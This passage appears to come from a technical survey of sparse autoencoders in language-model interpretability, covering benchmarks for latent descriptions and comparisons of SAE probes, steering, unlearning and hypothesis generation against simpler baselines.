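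The direct test is to rewrite the description and score it again. For the recipe latent, the evaluator starts with 100 texts written from examples that activate it, without using the description. The latent is active on 88 of them, so it responds reliably to something. The evaluator then looks through the failures and finds that the latent is active on cups and spoons but not on grams. The evaluator changes the first part of the description to "quantities in recipes, in cups or spoons" and tests it on fresh text. Sensitivity rises to 0.84 and precision is 0.91, so the problem was the original description.

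For the effect claim, the evaluator lists the words whose probability changed most in half of the contexts, writes a new prediction from them, and tests it in the other half, but no prediction succeeds. The evaluator therefore knows what activates the latent but not what effect it has. Another latent may have the same effect, so the next step would be to ablate both together.

Each rewrite gives a description another chance to pass by luck. If a bad description has a 10 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three passes is 27 per cent. The benchmark therefore allows a fixed number of rewrites, tests each on new text and allows the controls the same number. It reports scores for rewritten descriptions separately from scores for the originals. A latent that still fails may have a good description that the describer could not find, so "no adequate description found" is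 a more accurate verdict than "uninterpretable".

### Combining the scores

Averaging across tests can hide failures. If 80 per cent of latents pass each of the four tests, the average pass rate is 80 per cent, but only 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, of latents pass all four if the tests are independent.

Real tests are unlikely to be independent. With the same four pass rates, the share of latents passing all four tests could be as high as 80 per cent, if the same latents fail every test, or as low as 20 per cent, if each latent fails at most one. The separate pass rates don't determine this share, so the evaluator has to count the latents that pass all four.

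This count should be the headline figure, since a description that fails on any of the four claims is wrong about something. Even a perfect SAE would score below 100 per cent, because the tests make mistakes. If each test independently rejects 5 per cent of good descriptions, only about 81 per cent of them pass all four. Latents whose descriptions a computer can verify, such as "Arabic script", would show how high the figure can go in practice.

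Pass rates also don't show improvements that fall short of a pass mark. If every latent's sensitivity rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the pass rate would stay at zero. The average score for each claim is therefore also worth publishing, but not an average across claims, because high precision does not make up for a missing effect.

### How a high score can mislead

A describer can raise sensitivity by writing an overly narrow description. If the recipe latent's description were "the phrase 'two cups of flour'", nearly every text written to fit it would activate the latent. The description would score low on precision, because most texts that activate the latent don't contain the phrase. But the test has to include weak activations to show this, since the strongest ones might all contain the phrase.

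Narrow latents are harder to deal with than narrow descriptions. A latent that activates only on the word "cups" could pass all four tests with the description "the word 'cups'". A dictionary of such latents would score very well but reveal little more than an index of words would. The evaluator can find the single token that best predicts each latent and report results separately for latents that this token predicts almost perfectly.

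Training a describer to do well on one score can make its descriptions worse in other ways. Puri and colleagues tested descriptions from an earlier project whose describer was trained on examples chosen for high simulation scores. The 10% of latents with the best simulation scores did only slightly better than the rest on clarity, and did worse on purity. If designers start optimising for this benchmark, the evaluator should keep at least one test hidden from them.

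Test text can leak if the describer has seen the test passages, the SAE has trained on them, or the model that writes new texts copies its examples. Tian and colleagues checked for copying by measuring the longest run of tokens that two texts shared up to the point of activation. This run was five or more tokens long in 3.1 per cent of pairs of a new text and an original, compared with 3.7 per cent of pairs of originals, so copying of long passages was not a problem. Later describers may also train on published test text, so the evaluator should publish each round's text only after the round ends and use new text for the next.

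The judge may also favour descriptions from a related model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used GPT-4o mini both to write descriptions and to judge them. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that a language model acting as a judge favoured models trained on data from itself, from a model derived from it, or from another model in the same family. It did not test descriptions of latents, so the size of any bias here is unknown.

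An evaluator can measure a model's bias toward its own descriptions by having two unrelated models each describe the same latents and score both sets of descriptions. Suppose model A gives its own descriptions 0.80 and model B's 0.74, while model B gives its own 0.79 and model A's 0.75. Model A scores its own descriptions 6 points higher, and model B scores its own 4 points higher. Averaging the two gaps cancels any real difference in quality and leaves a bias of 5 points. Detecting a difference of that size between SAEs would require 1,570 latents per SAE.

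## Whether sparse autoencoders help detect known concepts

Someone who can name a concept, such as spam or a harmful request, and label examples of it needs only a classifier to detect it. An SAE helps if a probe on its features detects the concept better than a linear probe on the raw activations.

### Why a few latents might work better

An SAE adds no information about the text. It computes its latents from the activation and loses some of the activation in the process. For texts on which the same latents are active, an SAE probe is even a kind of linear probe. If the active latents are z = Ex + b and the probe's score is w · z, then

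w · z = (Eᵀw) · x + w · b

which is a linear function of x. The linear probe can use any direction in activation space, while the SAE probe can use only combinations of its latents' encoder directions.

Any advantage therefore has to come mainly from this restriction, which researchers call an inductive bias. Each activation vector in Gemma-2-9B contains 3,584 numbers, so a linear probe can almost always separate 20 texts perfectly, even if they are labelled at random. Some of the directions that separate the texts track the concept, while others track accidental differences, such as the harmful examples being shorter. If a few latents captured the concept, a probe limited to those latents would have fewer accidental differences to pick up, so it should need fewer examples and work better on new kinds of text.

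This argument holds only if someone chooses the right latents, and the usual way of choosing them relies on the same labels. Suppose there are ten texts, five with the concept and five without, and a latent unrelated to the concept has a different activation on each. The chance that its five highest activations all fall in one group is 2/252, or 0.8 per cent. In a dictionary of 16,384 such latents, about 130 would separate the groups perfectly by luck. Real latents are inactive on most texts, so the true number is lower, but the search can still select latents that separate the groups only by chance.

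### The test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested the argument on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether an athlete plays basketball or, harder, whether a headline appeared on the front page. They used SAEs for Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

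Their SAE probes used k-sparse probing, as in SAEBench, with 16 or 128 latents and activations from the last token only. They compared these probes with five methods that use the raw activations, including logistic regression, decision trees and a small neural network.

The researchers simulated a practitioner who, for each task, tries every available method, keeps the one with the highest AUC on validation data and applies it to the test data. They ran this procedure with the five baselines alone and again with SAE probes added. Picking the best of many SAE probes by test score would have made SAEs look better than they are, because some probes would score well by luck. Under the procedure they used, adding SAE probes can lower the test AUC. Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.87. The practitioner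 chooses the SAE probe and loses 0.02 in test AUC.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had not expected SAEs to help when data were plentiful, so they also tried four harder conditions.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result for SAE probes |
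|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | Between 5 and 95 per cent positive examples | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful average gain at any noise level |
| Shifted data | Test texts translated or altered, on eight tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

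With noisy labels or shifted data, validation scores would not have predicted test scores well, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

In one of the shifted tasks, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room" when the test texts were in French. A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on the English texts but 0.64 on the French ones, because it was not active on the French phrase at all. This failure of sensitivity carried over to the probe.

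The researchers also tested whether accidental correlations caused the probes' drop in AUC on shifted text. On three of the shifted tasks, they had a language model rank the eight main latents by relevance, then removed the least relevant. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the drop. The third task seemed to require all eight latents. Accidental correlations, which the inductive-bias argument is about, were therefore not the main cause.

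The main experiments favoured the baselines by using layer 20, where the baselines did best. A concept might have its own latent at one layer but be spread over many latents at another, and that spread would hurt a probe limited to 16 latents more than a linear probe. Across eight SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B, from the original ReLU SAE to the Matryoshka SAE, probing improved slightly with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant.

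### Pooling across tokens

These probes used only the last token, which may not carry everything relevant in a long text. In 2024, Bricken and others at Anthropic had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed linear probes at detecting misuse related to biology. Their SAE probes used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text.

When Kantamneni and colleagues tried max-pooling on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. The baselines, however, still used only the last token. Max-pooling works poorly on raw activations, because each number in an activation mixes many features and its highest value could come from any of them. The researchers therefore added a better baseline, the attention probe, whose score is

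Σₜ aₜ(xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. Training adjusts q, which sets how much weight each token gets, and v, the direction that indicates the concept. Suppose a text has three tokens, with values of 3, 0 and 0 for xₜ · q and 2, 0 and 0 for xₜ · v. The first token gets a weight of 0.91, so the score is 0.91 × 2 = 1.82. Averaging xₜ · v over the tokens would give 0.67, and using the last token alone would give 0.

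The SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent when attention probes were added to the baselines. These percentages reflect small counts. They match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 but no whole number of wins out of 60, so some datasets may have dropped out of the comparison. If so, adding attention probes reduced the SAE probes' wins from nine to four.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report a clearer advantage. Their SAE classifiers scored above 0.8 F1 on safety-related tasks and outperformed classifiers that used the model's raw activations or simple word counts. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the raw-activation baselines used only the last token. They add that pooling alone cannot explain why the two studies disagree, because both examined it. Isolating the cause would require a comparison with the same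 model, data, latents and type of classifier.

In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI trained probes on GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes generally outperformed last-token linear probes, except on film reviews when training data were scarce. The SAE probes generalised worse than linear probes to new languages or conversation formats in two of four comparisons.

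Tillman and Mossing also tested a method that needs no SAE. They added a question after the text, such as whether it contains violence, and trained a linear probe on the last token of the prompt. This "prompted probe" needed less training data than the SAE probe and did about as well when data were plentiful. Combining the two methods helped little. They suggest that the question causes the model to gather the relevant information at the last token, while max-pooling collects it from across the text. The prompted probe requires extra computation for every text, whereas most of the computation for an SAE goes into training it once.

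### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

Smith and colleagues studied one task in more depth, recognising when a user is asking for something harmful. They expected SAE probes to do best out of distribution, meaning on text unlike the training data. Their training set of 4,046 prompts included harmful requests, some disguised with jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals), and harmless tasks involving harmful-looking text, such as counting its words. The out-of-distribution test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks not in the training set. All the probes used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

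| Probe | On text like the training data | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activation | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of 0.999 |
| Best single latent | Failed to fit even the training set | Below the linear probe, though sometimes close after finetuning |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | About 0.002 below the linear probe | 0.048 below the linear probe |

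The last gap means that, out of distribution, the linear probe misranked at most one pair of prompts in 1,000, while the probe on the reconstruction misranked about one in 20.

A probe on the reconstruction can use information from every latent, so using too few latents doesn't explain its lower score. The SAE must have lost or distorted something useful. It kept enough information to classify familiar prompts almost perfectly, and the loss mattered only when the prompts changed.

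The original SAEs were not trained on the model's own chat responses, and Smith and colleagues suspected that these SAEs lacked chat-specific latents. Finetuning them on chat data closed about half the gap between the sparse SAE probes and the linear probe. The loss from reconstruction fell less, from 0.048 to 0.039. Max-pooling helped only a little, perhaps because the model already gathers information about harm at the token that ends the user's message.

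The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because the team had used SAE latents to find and remove accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. Without that step, the linear probe might have learned those differences and generalised less well.

Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, especially if it depends on the values of whoever writes the labels, so even a perfect SAE might underperform. Or the concept may be simple but the SAE may have learned it badly, which better training could fix. The SAE might also represent accidental patterns just as well as the real one, so that using fewer latents would not favour the real one.

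### What DeepMind concluded

In March 2025, the team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" and exploring other directions. It claimed that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It still planned to use them as one tool among others, and it did not claim that they are useless or that nobody should work on them.

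The probing results alone would not have changed the team's direction. Smith and colleagues also cited other groups' negative results on probing, unlearning and steering, and faults in SAEs such as absorption and low sensitivity. They still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, particularly for investigating puzzling model behaviour. They described Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging sign and could imagine returning to SAE research if there was significant progress on the core problems.

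### What the negative results count against

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, not whether SAEs represent concepts clearly or completely. He expects that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise much better. If depending on such concepts doesn't help, he argues, the result counts against interpretability in general for this kind of task, rather than against SAEs specifically.

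A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse performance from the SAEs would have been acceptable, but the size of the gap suggested that they had not found the right concept. Whether the problem is with SAEs or with interpretability matters little to someone who needs to detect harmful requests.

Another participant in the discussion with Marks suggested that the model might have its own notion of harm, which agrees with the labels in most cases but not all. The linear probe would then learn the labellers' notion, while the SAE might correctly represent the model's. On this view, a better test would be to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

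Such a mismatch probably isn't the whole explanation. Linear probes did clearly better than the best SAE design on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, even though every concept tested was a true feature.

A further objection is that linear probes learn from labels, while an SAE's dictionary is fixed before any labels are used. This matters, for example, when *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.998 for a supervised image classifier and 0.897 for the best combination of latents, though the paper warns that the two did not have equal supervision. The objection is weaker against the studies by Kantamneni and by Smith, because their SAE probes used the same labels as the linear probes to choose and weight latents.

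SAEs might have an advantage where labels are missing. Marks thinks interpretability is mostly valuable for overseeing a model's reasoning without data that isolates that reasoning. His example is a classifier that uses gender to guess people's professions. In earlier work, he and his colleagues reduced this bias by removing latents that people judged irrelevant to the profession, without examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepts that this makes the demonstration less impressive, but he still thinks the approach could work where no such shortcut exists. Another commenter doubts that such cases would be common, since people could put the same effort into creating the missing data.

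A few labelled examples may be enough to train a probe for a known concept. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained linear, attention and SAE probes on 1 to 10 examples of spam or dishonest answers. Using many negative examples, rather than the same number as positives, raised the average AUC of the five best probes by about 0.05. On spam, doubling the number of positives with examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real ones.

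Without labels, a user has to find the right latent by its description, so the description has to be accurate. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it.

### Where SAE probes have won or drawn

Probes differ considerably between tasks in how well they transfer to new data. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise whether a question is answerable. Linear probes outperformed SAE latents on data like the training set, but results on four other datasets were mixed, and the performance of both methods varied widely.

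SAE probes did better in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Goodfire, an interpretability company, helped the Japanese technology company Rakuten detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agent. To protect customers' privacy, the probes had to be trained on artificial messages and then used on real ones. On real messages, SAE probes detected a larger share of the personal details than other probes did, including attention probes that Goodfire had tuned extensively. Rakuten then deployed the SAE probes.

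Goodfire also reports that SAE probes had an F1 score of 96 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for prompting the same language model. This comparison does not include other probes. A smaller model that Goodfire finetuned for the task did as well as the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of personal details, and better when partial matches counted.

Weak pooling can't explain this result, because the baselines included attention probes. Goodfire suggests that the change from artificial to real messages may have been unusually large, or that its relatively small dictionary of 32,768 latents may have split concepts less. The task also differed because it involved labelling individual tokens and included a lot of Japanese. In a separate test on text like the training data, SAE probes did not beat the baselines on English alone. The result comes from one company's private data, so it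 needs to be replicated elsewhere.

*SAE-Audit* (2026) found no clear difference between an SAE probe and a probe on the raw activations in predicting the outcomes of clinical trials. The interval for the difference included zero in all four comparisons. The SAE probe used each latent's highest activation, average activation and share of active tokens. A simpler SAE probe, limited to 1,600 verified concepts labelled as clinical, scored 64.9 per cent for predicting dropout, compared with 67.0 per cent for the first SAE probe. Someone who needs to inspect what a classifier relies on might accept this 2-point loss if the concept labels are accurate.

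## Whether sparse autoencoders help steer a model

The best-known demonstration of an SAE is a steering experiment. In 2024, Anthropic amplified latents related to the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude, and the model mentioned the bridge in all its answers. Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, points out in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) that Anthropic did not compare this with simpler methods, such as prompting the model to do so. When Potts and others made that comparison, SAEs performed much worse than the simpler methods. Researchers have since argued about whether SAE directions steer poorly in general or whether the comparison used the wrong latents.

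### From a latent to a score

To steer with latent i, a researcher adds its decoder direction dᵢ to the activation h at each token:

h′ = h + αdᵢ

The number α is the steering strength. A common variant, clamping, holds the latent at α regardless of its natural activation zᵢ, which gives h′ = h + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ. Ablation is clamping with α = 0. The researcher has to search for an edit strong enough to change the model's output but not so strong that the output becomes nonsense.

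In the usual scoring method, a language model gives each steered answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it includes the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the user's instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) includes some scored answers from Gemma-2-9B. With a latent labelled "alcohol" clamped to a high value, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against drinking too much. The judge gave the answer 1 for fluency, 2 for the concept and 2 for following the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. With a "China" latent, the model answered a question about what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing. That answer got full marks for the concept but 0 for following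 the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with other steering methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from existing descriptions of SAE latents, so every concept came with a latent that was supposed to represent it. These are the average scores over the four combinations of model and layer:

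| Method | How it steers | Score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a written instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the model's weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Adds one direction, trained for the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Adds the average activation on text with the concept, minus the average on text without it | 0.239 |
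| SAE | Adds the direction of the latent described as the concept | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | Adds the direction of the latent that best detects the concept | 0.157 |

The lowest score above zero is 1, which an answer gets when all three ratings are 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at most one in six SAE-steered answers got at least 1 on all three ratings. With prompting, at least 45 per cent did.

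The SAE scored not far below difference-in-means. Both methods add a single direction, but ReFT-r1 does too and scored more than twice as high as either, so a single direction can steer much better than it does in those two methods. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions may explain part of the SAE's low score.

### Choosing latents by what they do

A latent that detects a concept is not necessarily good at producing it. In 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov therefore proposed choosing latents with an *output score*, which measures whether amplifying a latent makes the tokens its direction points towards more likely. They found that latents rarely scored highly on both this and a corresponding score for the input. Discarding latents with low output scores improved steering two- to threefold, which made SAEs perform as well as some supervised methods.

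In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about whole SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared each one's interpretability score with its steering score. The rank correlation was about 0.3, so an SAE with more interpretable latents is only slightly more likely to be better for steering.

Smaller studies also suggest that results depend on how the steering is done. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) found that steering at constant strength often made the model repeat a single word. Xie therefore steered with one latent associated with reasoning and reduced the strength with each token. This method outperformed difference-in-means on mathematical reasoning and matched it on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a self-published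 attempt to recreate the bridge demonstration with an open model, reports better results than AxBench would suggest. Steering was still worse than a direct instruction, and using several Eiffel Tower latents at once was hardly better than using a single good latent.

### The 2026 reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They kept its scoring method but replaced both the latents and their labels. Instead of asking a language model to describe each latent, they used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". A latent picks out a post if it is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They then scored how well each latent matched each tag with a version of F1 that assumes the tag applies to 1 post in 1,000:

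F1 = 2s / (1 + s + 999f)

Here s is the share of tagged posts that the latent picks out, and f is the share of untagged posts. A latent that picks out 80 per cent of the baseball posts scores 0.89 if it picks out no other posts, 0.57 if it picks out 1 in 1,000 of them, and 0.14 if it picks out 1 in 100. The score strongly favours latents that are active on little besides the topic.

They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with low output scores, then kept the 50 best tag-latent pairs from each forum. For each pair, they tried 20 steering strengths on 20 instructions. Their SAEs, with an L0 of about 10, were much sparser than those in AxBench.

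With these changes, SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, and on several forums equalled it. It still fell short of prompting. Some of the changes mattered more than others:

- *Strength.* Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one strength for every latent, but Wu and colleagues also chose a strength for each concept. When the reply tuned the strength for 100 random latents with their original descriptions, the scores were about as low as AxBench had reported.
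- *Sparsity.* Less sparse SAEs steered about as well.
- *Output score.* Leaving it out of the selection made steering only modestly worse.
- *Choice of latents.* The selected latents steered better than random ones even when both kept their original descriptions. At least part of the gain must therefore come from the latents themselves.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks. LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts, while the SAE was scored on tags that Jørgensen and Hansen chose because a latent matched them well. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, which suggests that the tags were easier and that LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also didn't test difference-in-means on the tags, although the tagged posts would have supplied the examples it needs.

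Easier tags can't explain everything. On the rating for including the concept, the gap between the SAE and prompting mostly closed. The remaining difference in overall score presumably comes from fluency and following the instruction, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a controlled form of damage to the model. They also object that prompting is an unfair standard, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a reasonable point about what the experiment shows about SAEs, but it doesn't matter to someone who just wants a model to talk about baseball.

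The result also needs to be repeated on other models. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their method on one layer of Gemma-2-9B and seven of the forums, and it also worked on a second layer and the other four forums. When they tried it on Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of SAEs, they could not steer the model well.

Potts, one of AxBench's authors, answered in June 2026 with a song, *Methodological disaster zone*, which makes fun of SAEs in one verse and of his own preferred methods in the next. His notes to the lyrics repeat AxBench's argument that SAEs are not competitive at this kind of steering, but don't discuss the reply's experiments. He also estimates that retraining the public SAEs for the Gemma 2 models would cost between $210,000 and $350,000 in computing, and argues that thousands of small supervised models could be cheaper than one large SAE. The cost of training matters less to users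 who can download an SAE that someone else has trained.

### Controlling the language of the output

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score, out of 100, is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and how relevant the answers are. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, difference-in-means on the residual stream averaged 84.5, and an SAE version of the same method averaged 42.3. The SAE version did worse in all 32 languages, by between 2 points (Tibetan, where both methods nearly always failed) and 86 points (Vietnamese). Prompting averaged about 67, partly because it nearly always failed when the target language was English.

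The SAE version uses no descriptions and does not pick out a single latent. It takes the average code z on text in the target language, subtracts the average code on text in the source language, and decodes the difference. Since every activation equals its reconstruction plus an error e, the two methods are closely related:

average h (target) − average h (source) = D × (difference in average z) + (difference in average e)

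The left side is the residual-stream direction, and the first term on the right is the SAE's direction before scaling. If the SAE captured everything that distinguishes the two languages, the directions would be the same. A large gap at the same layer and edit size would therefore mean the SAE leaves something important in its error term.

The benchmark did not hold those conditions equal. SAEs were available at only five layers, and Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the selected settings were layer 20 for the residual stream and layer 25 for the SAE. The strengths are also unclear, because the survey gives 5 for both methods but the benchmark's text gives 15 as the best strength for the SAE. The survey concludes that the residual-stream method was better as a complete procedure, but that the experiment can't show whether the SAE itself caused the difference. Choosing latents might also help.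 According to *CLaS-Bench*, Chou and colleagues (2025) switched a model's language with up to 90 per cent success by changing a single latent.

### Unlearning

In unlearning, the opposite task, researchers try to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, such as how to make biological weapons, without harming its other abilities. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) set the relevant latents to negative values, because setting them to zero had little effect. This method could suppress several topics at once, but its side effects were at least as large as those of an existing method that did not use an SAE.

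Later methods try to reduce the side effects. Dynamic SAE Guardrails intervenes only when latents indicate that a prompt concerns the forbidden subject. Others, such as CRISP, use an SAE to guide a permanent change to the model's weights, so that nobody can restore the knowledge just by switching off the intervention. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against ranking these methods by their published scores. Farrell and colleagues, for example, tested only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 of 1,273 questions for one Gemma model and 522 for another. A fair comparison would test every method with the same questions, checks of retained ability and attempts to reteach the knowledge.

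### Latent, label or selection rule

Suppose a user wants a model to write about baseball, steers with a latent described as "baseball", and gets nothing about baseball. If the outputs are consistently about cricket, the description is wrong but the latent works. If another latent does produce baseball, the rule for choosing the latent is at fault. If no latent does, but a difference-in-means direction at the same layer does, the dictionary lacks a usable direction for baseball. If the difference-in-means direction also fails, the layer or the steering method may be to blame, in which case the result is weak evidence about SAEs.

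AxBench's main SAE score mixes these failures together because Wu and colleagues chose each latent by its description. For their second SAE score, they chose each latent by how well it detected the concept in labelled text, which removed the dependence on descriptions and separated the failures a little. The score did not rise, so bad descriptions can't be the whole explanation.

Jørgensen and Hansen also chose latents mainly by how well they detected a topic, but their latents steered much better. The most likely reason is that AxBench needed a latent for every concept on its list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the best matches and ignore tags that had none. If so, some SAE latents steer well, but a user with a particular concept in mind may not find one for it.

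### What steering reveals about a description

Steering uses only a latent's decoder direction, so it tests the claim about the latent's effect but not precision or sensitivity. Jørgensen and Hansen's suggestion that successful steering would confirm a latent's "ground truth" label is therefore too strong.

Even the effect is narrower than it seems. The reply clamped latents to values between 100 and 575 on every token, although they are normally inactive on most tokens. As in the patching counterexample, this edit may work through a pathway the model does not otherwise use. The judge also checks only one proposed concept, so "dinosaurs" and "prehistory" could both get full marks for a latent that makes a model write about dinosaurs, fossils and volcanoes.

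Poor steering doesn't necessarily refute a latent's description, either. A description such as "active on baseball" implies nothing about the output, and the overall score can be zero even when the predicted effect occurs, as with the answer about Beijing. To test a claim about a latent's effect on the output, an evaluator should therefore use only the concept rating and compare it with other latents' concept ratings at the same steering strength.

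The judge can also miss the effect. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with a latent labelled "cavalry", the model turned a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse, and the judge scored the concept 0. When they steered with one labelled "Spain", the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, and the judge again gave 0. A person might have accepted either output, or decided that "horses" and "Spanish" were better labels.

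## Whether sparse autoencoders help find what nobody specified

Probing and steering start with a concept the user has chosen. Someone who wants to know why some headlines attract more clicks, or what is wrong with a dataset, is still looking for the concept. SAEs have done better at these tasks than at probing and steering, although simpler methods sometimes find the same things.

### The argument from unknown concepts

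*Position*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues, argues that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts. An unknown concept need not be unfamiliar. Everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not know beforehand that surprise predicts clicks. The argument runs as follows:

1. The large negative results, on probing, steering and unlearning, all concern known concepts.
2. Users have good alternatives for these tasks. A probe on the raw activations loses no information, and developers already train models to follow instructions such as "mention the bridge".
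3. The alternatives cannot easily list candidate concepts. A probe needs labels for a concept before it can detect it, whereas an SAE supplies thousands of candidates, from which the user can select those that meet some criterion.
4. Errors do less harm in discovery. Once a latent has suggested a concept, the researcher can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the latent. A latent that misses half of all surprising headlines is a poor detector of surprise, but it can still suggest the idea.

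The fourth step is correct for false leads, since a test on new data will expose them, but such a test doesn't reveal leads the researcher missed. If a latent responds to surprise but its description is "exclamation marks", the researcher will test exclamation marks, find nothing and never test surprise.

The pattern in the first step may also arise because failures are easier to see on tasks with known concepts, which come with correct answers. Open-ended tasks usually have no correct answers to check against, so a weak method can look impressive on them. Experiments are most informative when researchers hide a known answer from the method or test its suggestions on data it has not seen.

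### Hypotheses from labelled text

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) did both in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. The same five researchers wrote *Position*, whose main positive example is therefore their own work.

Their method, HypotheSAEs, starts with a collection of texts and an outcome for each, such as restaurant reviews and their star ratings. They convert each text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and train a small SAE, with roughly a thousand latents, on the embeddings. They then predict the outcome from the latents using a regression with an L1 penalty, which they adjust until exactly 20 latents remain. For each remaining latent, a language model compares texts that activate it strongly with texts that activate it weakly, and writes a description. The model does this three times, and the researchers keep the description with the best F1 score on 200 other texts.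 Each description they keep becomes a hypothesis about what predicts the outcome.

They also prove how far a hypothesis can fall short of the latent behind it. Let Z be 1 when the latent is active on a text, C be 1 when the description applies, and Y be an outcome between 0 and 1. The latent's *separation* is

S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|

and S(C) is the same quantity for the description. Then

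|S(C) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − m) / min(P(C = 0), P(Z = 0))

where m is the smaller of the description's precision and sensitivity. Suppose a latent has a separation of 0.20, m is 0.9, and both the latent and the description pick out about a tenth of the texts. The right-hand side is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, so the hypothesis must have a separation of at least 0.09. If m were 0.8, the right-hand side would be 0.22 and the proof would guarantee nothing. The significant hypotheses about headlines had separations between 0.09 and 0.26, so only very accurate descriptions would benefit from the guarantee. The tests on new data matter more.

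For those tests, a language model labelled held-out texts for each hypothesis. Movva and colleagues then put all 20 hypotheses in one regression and counted how many predicted the outcome, using a significance threshold of 0.05/20 to account for testing 20 at once. Of the three rival methods, BERTopic groups embeddings into topics, NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe its neurons, and HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses.

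| Method | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Speeches in Congress | Total out of 60 | Cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

NLParam and HypoGeniC learned from at most 20,000 texts because of their cost, while HypotheSAEs used all 114,000 training speeches. More data can't fully explain HypotheSAEs' lead, because the lead was widest on the headlines, where every method had the full training set.

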